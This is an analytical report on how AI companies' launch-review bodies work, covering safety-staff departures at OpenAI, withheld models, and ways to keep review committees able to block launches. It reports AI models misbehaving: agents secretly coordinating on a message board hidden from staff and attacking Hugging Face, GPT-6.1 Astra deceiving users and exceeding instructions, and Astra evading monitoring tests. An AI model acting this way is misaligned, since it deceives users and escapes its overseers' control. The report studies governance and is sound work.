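The last column is the most uniform, since none of these documents requires a company to publish a reviewer's disagreement. A launch that went ahead despite strong objections could therefore look the same from outside as one that everybody supported. Some gaps in the other columns would be easy to fill, since a company could publish its reviewers' names and terms without revealing anything about a model.

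### Separate safety teams or safety staff inside research

These rules cover the final decision, but that decision also depends heavily on the people who prepare the reports. Companies disagree about whether those people should work in a separate safety department or alongside the researchers who build the models. OpenAI moved towards the second arrangement in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

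The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that different leaders are now responsible for different risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work in April 2025, so the company seems to have moved back and forth between dividing the work and giving it to one team.

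Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for integration in a memo to staff, saying he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." A reviewer who works on a model from the beginning can get it changed early, rather than asking for a delay after first seeing it finished. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, because its staff are too far from the engineering.

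Critics of integration reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, since its managers are also responsible for finishing models. Dividing the work by subject also means that no single team sees all the risks of a model. The biology and cybersecurity specialists might each accept their own share of the risk without anyone asking whether the total is too high. A separate team with a name and a leader is also easier for regulators, reporters and staff to hold responsible afterwards.

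The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Putting safety staff inside research helps them find dangers, which requires access to the work and the trust of the people doing it. But refusing a launch requires someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, which favours separation. A company can have both arrangements, but Credit Suisse did and still failed to act on Archegos. Neither is enough if nobody uses the power to refuse.

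The evidence from OpenAI is too limited to settle the matter. The company slowed Astra's development after the reorganisation, which suggests that the new structure didn't prevent caution. But OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that many AI developers use, so the company was under unusual pressure to be careful.

Integration also makes less difference at OpenAI than either side implies, because the same chief executive makes the final decision either way. The difference is how many research managers an objection has to get past. A judge should ask whether a specialist inside a research team can take an objection directly to the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, and whether anyone has done so.

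### Ethics boards and internal auditors

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, addresses some of the questions the companies leave open. It identifies five choices in designing a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. It sets out options for each without recommending a single design. The list is useful because a bad choice on one point can undo a good choice on another. If a board's decisions aren't binding, for example, its independent members may end up in the position of Axon's former advisers.

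Schuett proposed a different kind of check in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors would examine whether the company's reviews work, but would not approve launches. They would report directly to the board, independently of senior management, and could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that executives may capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practice.

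Internal auditors checking a body that has lost its dissenter would see drafts and withdrawn plans that outsiders would not. They could also copy the government's fake-study test by submitting an old, flawed case as a current one. But they would assess the process during or after the review, and if they found that the reviewers had missed a danger, it would still be up to the board to stop the launch.

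Outside ratings of the companies' procedures have been low. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries, with scores from 8% to 35%. The scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a careful company that publishes little could score badly. They can't show whether reviewers would block a particular launch.

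In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that it had put through the final safety evaluations. One company replied that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. That may be reasonable, but a reviewer should know which tests the company did not repeat on the final version.

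### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems.

These assessors have less time and access than the original promise suggested. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more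 restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

An assessor who finds a problem still needs someone to act on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A four-month project may also end before the launch that most needs an objection.

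Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right doesn't give it the power to block a launch, but it lets Apollo tell outsiders if it can't see enough to judge a model. The companies' internal procedures don't promise outsiders that information.

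## Departures and withheld launches at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Many of OpenAI's best-known safety staff left between 2024 and 2026. Yet in August 2026 the company slowed the release of one model because of its hacking ability, and in September it cancelled the release of another. These decisions count against the simplest prediction, that a company stops blocking launches once its critics leave. They are weaker evidence that its reviewers would notice a less obvious danger, because both came soon after OpenAI's models had attacked another company. It is also unclear who at OpenAI made the decisions.

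### OpenAI's losses in 2024

Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI at OpenAI were still there that August. The figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, not from the company. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout, which sounds as if they left more from a sense of futility than from fear.

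Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. The company had promised it 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web. A second team, AGI Readiness, ended in October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage complained that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Hirschman treated exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) as alternatives, but Brundage left partly to be heard. He expected people to take his warnings more seriously from outside the industry, because they often dismiss insiders' warnings as hype.

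Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI also fired two researchers that year for allegedly leaking information. One of the researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on a safety team.

Most of these people did research or policy work and had no publicly known say in launches. The changes closest to launch decisions were on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which at first consisted mostly of executives, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). Obsolete names five employees besides Sam Altman among its first members. By April 2025, only two of those five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs at the company.

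The turnover probably made the committee more independent, because the five members who left all worked for Altman and most of the present members are outsiders. Counting departures alone would make the turnover look like a bad sign, so anyone assessing the committee also needs to know who replaced the people who left and whom the newcomers answer to.

Kokotajlo warned Goldman of groupthink among the staff who remained. He argued that the majority's opinion and people's own incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside an AI company, so it is unsurprising that each company concludes that its winning the race would benefit humanity. This idea is looser than Janis's model, which does not include financial incentives. It is closer to Vaughan's account of NASA and, like that account, implies that a newly hired critic would face the same incentives as the last one. OpenAI's spokesperson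 replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

### Who left in 2026

The 2026 departures include one person known to have led a body that reviews launches, and several who prepared the evidence for such reviews.

| Date | Person | Role in launch decisions, as far as is public | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | None known; objected to ChatGPT's adult mode | Fired |
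| July | Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems | His work covered tests for dangerous abilities | Left during a reorganisation |
| By mid-August | Sandhini Agarwal, OpenAI | Led the Safety Advisory Group in early 2025 | Left |
| By mid-August | Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist | None known | Left after OpenAI dissolved his former team in February |
| By mid-August | Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics | None known | Left after less than a year |
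| September | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic researcher | None known | Resigned |
| About October 1 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | None known; worked on safety tests and safety cases | Fired |
| By early October | David Robinson, OpenAI | Led the safety reports for 12 launches | Resigned |

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) includes Agarwal in a list of recent exits. Her departure is the most relevant to the Safety Advisory Group but one of the least informative, because she may have left the group before she left the company, and nobody has published a record of her advice on any launch.

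Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024. The Next Web reported both his departure and the decision to put the safety teams under a research executive, but did not give his reason for leaving. He may have opposed the reorganisation, or wanted another job after two years in the post.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that same month, which OpenAI denies. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the report, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn it. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so any dissenters on the team would count as reassigned, and a list of resignations would miss them. The public reports don't show whether any member had argued against a launch.

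Robinson's resignation is more informative because he explained it. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted the companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors. He thought new rules alone would not be enough. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

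Robinson knew the review process well, and he complained about its normal pace rather than one bad decision. His account is therefore useful evidence about the process, but a poor test of the reviewers. The 12 reports he led were for models that OpenAI launched, so they can't be used to measure how often someone stopped a launch.

When Coxon left Anthropic in September, Coxon gave a forecast similar to that of Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, who put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. A forecast about the whole field may explain why someone no longer wants to build AI, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's reviewers ignored an objection.

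Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear in the table, but this is weak evidence that they kept their critics. A departure usually becomes news when the person writes about it or a reporter finds out, and OpenAI probably gets more attention of this kind than most companies. The framework xAI published in 2025 didn't describe a launch committee, so outsiders couldn't have recognised a departing reviewer.

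### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI first said it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers replied about a week later in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee.

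Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on subjects that matter to a launch decision. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their jobs. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that was investigating how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni tested whether models behave as intended and also took part in the Hugging Face investigation.

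The two sides disagree about why the researchers were dismissed. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said, without publishing the details, that an investigation had found a breach of trust and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

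Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential material while doing useful safety work, and a company that has just had a security disaster has good reason to enforce such rules. OpenAI's explanation has also changed little since the first day. But the researchers say they acted within the working norms of the time. An investigator would need to see the written rule, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI treated colleagues who had shared similar material to settle that question.

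The dismissals could make other staff more cautious, whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak, and that employees can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal. They aren't neutral, and they no longer work at the company. Still, an employee who doesn't know exactly what conduct got the three dismissed will probably avoid many kinds of contact with outsiders. Thiokol's engineers were also treated worst after they spoke to people outside the company.

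NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared OpenAI would abandon its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company. OpenAI denied this, and its November agreements with outside assessors, including METR, suggest it had not dropped the idea.

### The objections to ChatGPT's adult mode

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI overrode a unanimous objection from its own advisers. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer an "adult mode" capable of erotic conversation. Employees had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and OpenAI had introduced its new council of wellbeing advisers only hours before the announcement.

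When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, every member objected. They argued that users might become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the restrictions. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with it. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite such concerns.

Errors in the system for detecting users' ages supported the second objection. At times it classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate had applied to all of them, about 12 million could have had access. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the error rate at roughly 10%, which would lower that figure to about 10 million.

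OpenAI also fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had objected to the plan. The company says her dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the allegation it made against her. Public statements can't settle her case or that of the three researchers. Even so, a colleague considering whether to object to a later product would know that she had objected and lost her job.

OpenAI delayed the feature's launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, but said the feature was still coming. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely and would do long-term research before deciding whether to offer it.

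The advisers were only one reason for this. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter. Some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for little profit. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

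The case resembles that of Axon's Taser drones, because in both a chief executive announced a product before listening to the advisers he had appointed. The wellbeing council had no veto, and its vote alone didn't stop the launch, but its members unanimously objected to a plan that the chief executive had publicly endorsed. Outside advisers whose main jobs are elsewhere may find it easier to object than employees do.

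### The models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The companies held back or restricted three models in 2026 because of what the models could do or how they behaved.

| Model | Decision | Stated grounds | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Released only to selected organisations | It could exploit the software flaws it found | Unclear |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Slowed from August 7, released in stages from September 3 | Hacking ability, with added urgency from the Hugging Face attack | Unclear; the framework gives the chief executive the final decision |
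| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled on September 28 | Deception, exceeding instructions and poor reporting to users | Unclear; the head of safety systems gave the reasons |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos rather than refusing to release it. Apple was among the partners with access, and the model could exploit flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). In June Anthropic released a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The restriction reduced the danger and still let Anthropic sell access. The public explanation concerns the model's abilities, so readers can't tell from it whether a reviewer demanded the limits or the product team proposed them.

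OpenAI slowed Astra in August. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and reported that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay. The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company restarted its largest planned run on August 28 and released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, with wider access to follow within days. The delay lasted less than four weeks, but it counts as a block because OpenAI held the launch until it had met new conditions.

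It is less clear whether the conditions were strict enough. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model would break into surrounding systems when it couldn't solve a task honestly. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. On jailbreak tests, where prompts are designed to defeat a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59%.

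According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that Astra often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so the results may overstate how often it would carry out such attacks in reality.

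These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI had shown that Astra would not repeat one kind of misconduct in conditions modelled on a known attack. That gives less assurance about new kinds of misconduct. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, made the general point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may leave the underlying problem in place.

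OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the company confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), the model had improved on its predecessor in some areas, but not enough in staying within its authority or telling users what it had done.

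Jain gives a specific explanation but doesn't name the decision-maker. The explanation is also hard to match to the *Preparedness Framework*, whose thresholds concern dangerous abilities rather than honesty or obedience. Misconduct could still matter under the framework, because OpenAI treats good behaviour as one of the safeguards on a model with Critical hacking ability. If that was the basis for the decision, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation. If OpenAI instead applied a separate, unpublished standard, the group might not have been involved.

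After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while trying to correct the faults. MacRumors reports that by late November OpenAI was adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT. An auditor could learn a lot by giving the GPT-6.2 models the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, provided OpenAI had not trained the newer models on those tests.

### Why OpenAI slowed down

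OpenAI says it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra's abilities. The attack seems to have been essential to the wider pause. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, and its agents had cooperated for months before the attack by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed, according to Fortune (2026). Astra took no part in the attack. Without the attack, OpenAI might have restricted only Astra instead of pausing training on several models.

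The review process also contributed, because someone had to run the tests that caused alarm about Astra. But reviewers need less courage to apply the framework's rule requiring a halt than to defend a judgment of their own. Still, OpenAI slowed down before it was certain of the Critical rating.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of the attack that caused it. After July, reporters and politicians were watching OpenAI closely, and 394 of its employees signed a petition for "pacing" AI development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the earlier departures may have helped bring about the pause by making the threat of further resignations credible. This is plausible, but Freedman was giving an outsider's opinion and offered no evidence from OpenAI's managers.

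Little evidence suggests that the law forced either decision. The European Union gained powers in August to inspect AI models before release, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to a page from US Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI may well have had these powers in mind. But the American review process was voluntary, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had also informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

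OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to slow down and to hurry. Another attack before the sale could have been disastrous for the share price. But delaying a flagship model gives customers a reason to buy from a rival, and Jackson reports that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic after the September decision. Investors were also reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the theory that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to make its technology sound impressive. So does the timing, since the news came the day before the company's annual developer conference, when it would presumably have preferred to show off a new model.

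For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most likely explanation is therefore that the model failed tests OpenAI cared about, though the company might have cared less about them before July. The incident and the review are complementary explanations, since an accident can make executives listen to test results they would previously have explained away. But banks with bad losses in 1998 didn't strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did, so OpenAI's caution in the first three months after an attack isn't a safe guide to its conduct two years later.

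### Whether the departures made a difference

Heidecke left and OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July, just before both holds. The holds suggest that these changes did not disable the company's reviews, but this evidence is weak, because a review body that has lost its dissenter may still react to a danger everyone can see.

The invented seven-member body can show how weak, in the version where ordinary members object only to visible warnings, with probability 0.2. After such a warning, seven ordinary members supply the two objections needed for a block with probability

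1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 42%

After a visible warning, the probability that the body blocks the launch is about 58% with the dissenter in one of the seats and about 42% without. A block is only 1.4 times as likely with the dissenter there, so seeing one should make an observer only slightly more confident that the dissenter remains. Without a visible warning, the dissenter objects alone and the body never blocks the launch. These probabilities are made up, but the point would hold for many others. The holds of August and September are evidence about launches that follow a visible warning, and much weaker evidence about the next launch without one.

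### OpenAI's record against the five predictions

The surviving predictions from groupthink research concern how a body works, so each needs a separate check.

1. *Early statements by leaders.* Altman announced adult mode before the wellbeing council had considered it. The council objected anyway, so his statement didn't silence the advisers. It may have discouraged employees from bringing up facts such as the age detector's errors, but nobody has published records that would show this. OpenAI also said in August that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), when the new safeguards were still unfinished. That is a warning sign, though a mild one, because the company had set conditions for the release.

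2. *Lack of a methodical procedure.* OpenAI had a written procedure for dangerous abilities and used it to slow Astra down. The weakness is that it was still rewriting the procedure while applying it. For adult mode, Altman promised the product before the company had solved age detection or learned to filter illegal content, which are the kinds of risk that a methodical review should examine first. Robinson's account of a rush between launches also fits this prediction. The record is therefore mixed, with the better procedure covering the more dangerous products.

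3. *Pressure on questioners and silence.* The four dismissals are consistent with this prediction, and so is Kokotajlo's claim in 2024 of a chilling effect on research about risks. OpenAI disputes that it punished anyone for objecting. The petition with 394 signatures suggests that many employees would still express concern in public, at least as a large group and on a subject where Altman agreed with them. It is safer to sign such a petition than to object alone to a particular launch. Only a confidential survey of the people who take part in reviews could show how common silence is.

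4. *Individual responsibility.* Jain gave the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra under her own name, which is better than an anonymous statement. But OpenAI hasn't published named votes or written reasons from individual reviewers, so this prediction can't be tested. Barez welcomed the cancellation and asked for a way to find out how OpenAI makes such decisions.

5. *Lack of outside contact.* OpenAI had more outside contact than this prediction would regard as dangerous. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, the UK institute tested Astra, and the wellbeing council commented on adult mode. The danger lies in what happens to employees who deal with outsiders, if Korbak's account of his dismissal is right. A company may keep its formal agreements with evaluators while its staff become too nervous to tell them anything useful.

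OpenAI shows warning signs on the first three points, but these don't establish groupthink. Its outside contact appears good, though there is one serious doubt about it, and it discloses too little to be judged on individual responsibility. Anthropic's public record is too thin for even this rough check. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its reviewers may have examined that conclusion carefully or simply accepted it.

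### What only insiders can check

An insider could establish whether OpenAI's reviewers caused the holds by comparing a few dates. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended delaying Astra before executives decided to, that would support the view that the review worked. If the group made its recommendation afterwards, it may only have endorsed the executives' decision. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful document would be the standard for deception and obedience, which would bind the company only if staff wrote it before the tests.

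The insider should also find out who was in the group in August and September, whether any member had wanted to launch, and whether the board's committee heard about the disagreement in time to act. At Anthropic, the equivalent evidence is the first release plan for Mythos Preview and any comments that led to tighter limits.

The largest gap in the public record concerns launches that went ahead. Reporters learned of the objections to adult mode because people told them, and of the cancelled model because the cancellation itself could be reported. If a reviewer objected to some other model and was overruled, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

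## Ways to keep a review body able to block

An insider may be able to repair a review body that has lost its dissenter. Nobody appears to have tested a repair on a safety committee that had just lost a member, so the evidence comes from experiments on students, studies of company boards, and arithmetic. A sensible review body would start by talking to the person who left, because memories fade and a new employer may limit what that person can say. It would then fill the seat, change the meetings and the voting rule, and arrange outside checks.

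### Ask the dissenter why

When a member leaves the review body, independent directors should hold the exit interview, without the chief executive or anyone who sponsored a launch, so that the member's reasons for leaving reach people who can act on them. Directors should also interview members whom managers have moved to other work.

The directors should ask a departing reviewer which launches they objected to, what happened to each objection, and which worrying test results nobody else is following up. They should also ask about exceptions the reviewer accepted in earlier years. If the reviewer left because an executive pressured the committee, that suggests a problem with appointments. A new member won't fix the problem if the reviewer describes standards slipping over several years, and the body should then reopen old approvals.

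The case for these interviews is mostly common sense. Outsiders learned far more from David Robinson's essay about the rush between launches at OpenAI than from his resignation alone, and a board could get the same information privately and sooner.

An interview fails if the person has too much money at stake to be frank. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in shares he had already earned when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but most people in his position would presumably have signed.

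A board should therefore release departing reviewers from any such promise, in writing, before the interview. It can still require them to keep trade secrets confidential, except when reporting dangers to directors and regulators. Some will stay polite anyway because they want a reference or have friends at the company, so a second conversation six months later may be more useful than the first. Others will be bitter, so directors should check what they hear against the drafts and minutes.

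### Choose the successor outside the launch chain

If the executives who want a launch, or the managers who answer to them, choose the next reviewer, they can pick someone agreeable without breaking a rule. It is better for a board committee with no launch targets to make the appointment. Fixed terms and a rule that allows removal only for misconduct or neglect then help protect the new member from being removed over an unwelcome vote.

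The best evidence for giving members secure terms is that directors of Chinese companies dissented less when they could still be reappointed. This favours a single long term over the renewable one-year terms of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The evidence from banks on whom the chief risk officer reports to is thinner.

Members with secure appointments have one less reason to keep quiet, but they may still not object. Directors of the Israeli companies rarely dissented even though the chief executive hadn't chosen them. Whoever appoints members also has to look for someone with a record of dissenting.

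The details can undo this remedy:

- If all the terms end together, one appointer can replace the whole body. Staggered terms prevent this, and they also prevent a sudden loss of experience like the one that followed NASA's six-year limit.
- An empty seat is as useful to an impatient executive as a compliant member. A charter can forbid major launches once a seat has been vacant for, say, 60 days.
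- "Cause" can stretch. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed disagree about whether it had good cause. Somebody outside management should decide whether cause exists.
- A member who is also an employee can keep the seat and lose the job, so the protection has to cover both.

Secure terms also protect members who are lazy, obstructive or captured, though a small body with staggered terms can outlast one bad appointment.

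### Change how the meeting runs

A new member with good protection can still join a meeting that wastes the objection. The following procedure costs a few hours per launch:

1. Each member reads the file and writes down a judgment, the reasons for it and any missing evidence. A secretary collects these before anyone has discussed the launch.
2. The secretary circulates the reasons without names.
3. Discussion starts with the objections and with facts that only one member mentioned. The chair and the sponsoring executive speak last.
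4. Members vote by name and give their reasons.
5. The secretary sends every dissent to the board, in the dissenter's own words, before the launch.

Having the leader speak last has the strongest support, since groups with directive leaders brought up fewer facts in several experiments. This doesn't work when everyone already knows what the leader wants. After Sam Altman had publicly announced ChatGPT's adult mode, staying silent at a meeting would not have hidden his preference. The rule therefore has to cover announcements, launch dates and promises to investors as well as meetings.

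Private judgments help because people feel less pressure to conform when they decide alone, according to earlier research cited in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups* (Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer, 2016). The paper also cites findings that members of a majority dislike changing their minds in front of others. This is a reason to keep the first judgments anonymous and record names only on the final vote, since the experiments on accountability suggest that people are more careful when they are individually accountable. The written judgments have to include reasons, because members who submit only a yes or no may find that they agree and end the discussion.

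Sending dissent directly to the board addresses the failure before the Challenger launch, when the top officials never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The dissenters' exact wording matters because a manager's summary can turn "we recommend against launching" into "some concerns, now resolved". Sending the dissent achieves little if the board reads it after the launch, or if company lawyers who fear a lawsuit discourage members from writing down their doubts.

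### Let members talk privately

Swaab and colleagues also tested letting members send one another messages that the rest of the group couldn't see. In their largest group experiment, 197 students formed 50 teams, most with four members, and worked entirely by text. Each team acted as a company's board and ranked three firms as possible acquisitions. One member had all the facts that showed which firm was best, and the others initially preferred the worst one.

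The researchers scored each ranking from 1 to 6 and gave 0 to teams that couldn't agree. A score of 5 or 6 meant the team had put the best firm first.

| How the team communicated | Public messages only | Secret messages also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Email | 0.92 | 2.67 |
| All teams | 1.70 | 2.70 |

Only about 12% of members used the secret channel, and four-fifths of those belonged to the majority. Yet majority members in teams with the channel asked an average of 6.4 questions about the dissenter's view and the distribution of facts, compared with 2.9 in teams without it. The dissenters didn't speak up more. Swaab and colleagues argue that a majority that can't see who is talking to whom feels less in control of the discussion, so it listens more carefully. A separate experiment with simulated colleagues supports this explanation, because the effect appeared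 only when people expected others to use the channel.

With little effort, a chair can tell members at the start that they may confer in private, and can schedule a break so that they expect private discussion to happen.

The result deserves some caution because nobody in these experiments met face to face and nearly all of the gain came from the email teams. The difference between email and live chat was only marginally significant, however (p = .079). Some of the gain may reflect fewer deadlocks rather than better choices, and even the teams with secret messages usually failed to put the best firm first.

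The method also needs a dissenter who has something new to say, so it doesn't help a body whose members have all read the same reassuring summary. Private talk could also let a majority settle the matter without the dissenter present, and it leaves gaps in the minutes. A body that allows it should require members to bring any new fact back to the full meeting.

### Lower the number of objections needed

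If a suitable successor is hard to find, the body can make each objection count for more. Suppose that seven ordinary members each object to an unsafe launch with probability 0.1 and to a safe one with probability 0.03, independently of one another. If *q* is a member's probability of objecting, then

P(at least one objection) = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁷

P(at least two objections) = 1 − (1 − *q*)⁷ − 7*q*(1 − *q*)⁶

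| Rule | Unsafe launches blocked | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two objections block | 15% | 2% |
| One objection blocks | 52% | 19% |

Letting a single objection block a launch would stop more unsafe launches here than restoring the lost dissenter under the old rule, which would raise the share blocked to only about 33%. But the single-objection rule would also hold up roughly one safe launch in five.

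Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe launches are and how much harm they do. If 10 launches in 100 are unsafe, the change stops about 4 more of them and delays about 16 more safe ones. The change is then worthwhile if letting an unsafe launch through is more than about four times as bad as delaying a safe one. If only 1 launch in 100 is unsafe, it has to be more than about 47 times as bad. Delaying a model for a few weeks would easily meet either threshold if the model could help someone attack a power grid, but delaying a minor update might not.

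The calculation assumes that members object as often under the new rule as under the old one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) give a reason to doubt this in *Convicting the Innocent*. In their model of juries, requiring a unanimous verdict to convict can increase wrongful convictions and also produce many wrongful acquittals, because jurors change how they vote. A rule that lets one objection block a launch has the same structure, since the launch needs everyone's approval.

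On a seven-member body where one objection blocks a launch, your objection changes the result only if the other six members have all approved. If safe and unsafe launches are equally common, and each member sees a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, then bad evidence on its own makes the launch 70% likely to be unsafe. But if your six colleagues approved because their evidence looked good, the chance that the launch is unsafe falls to about 1.4%. You would conclude that your evidence was misleading, and approve.

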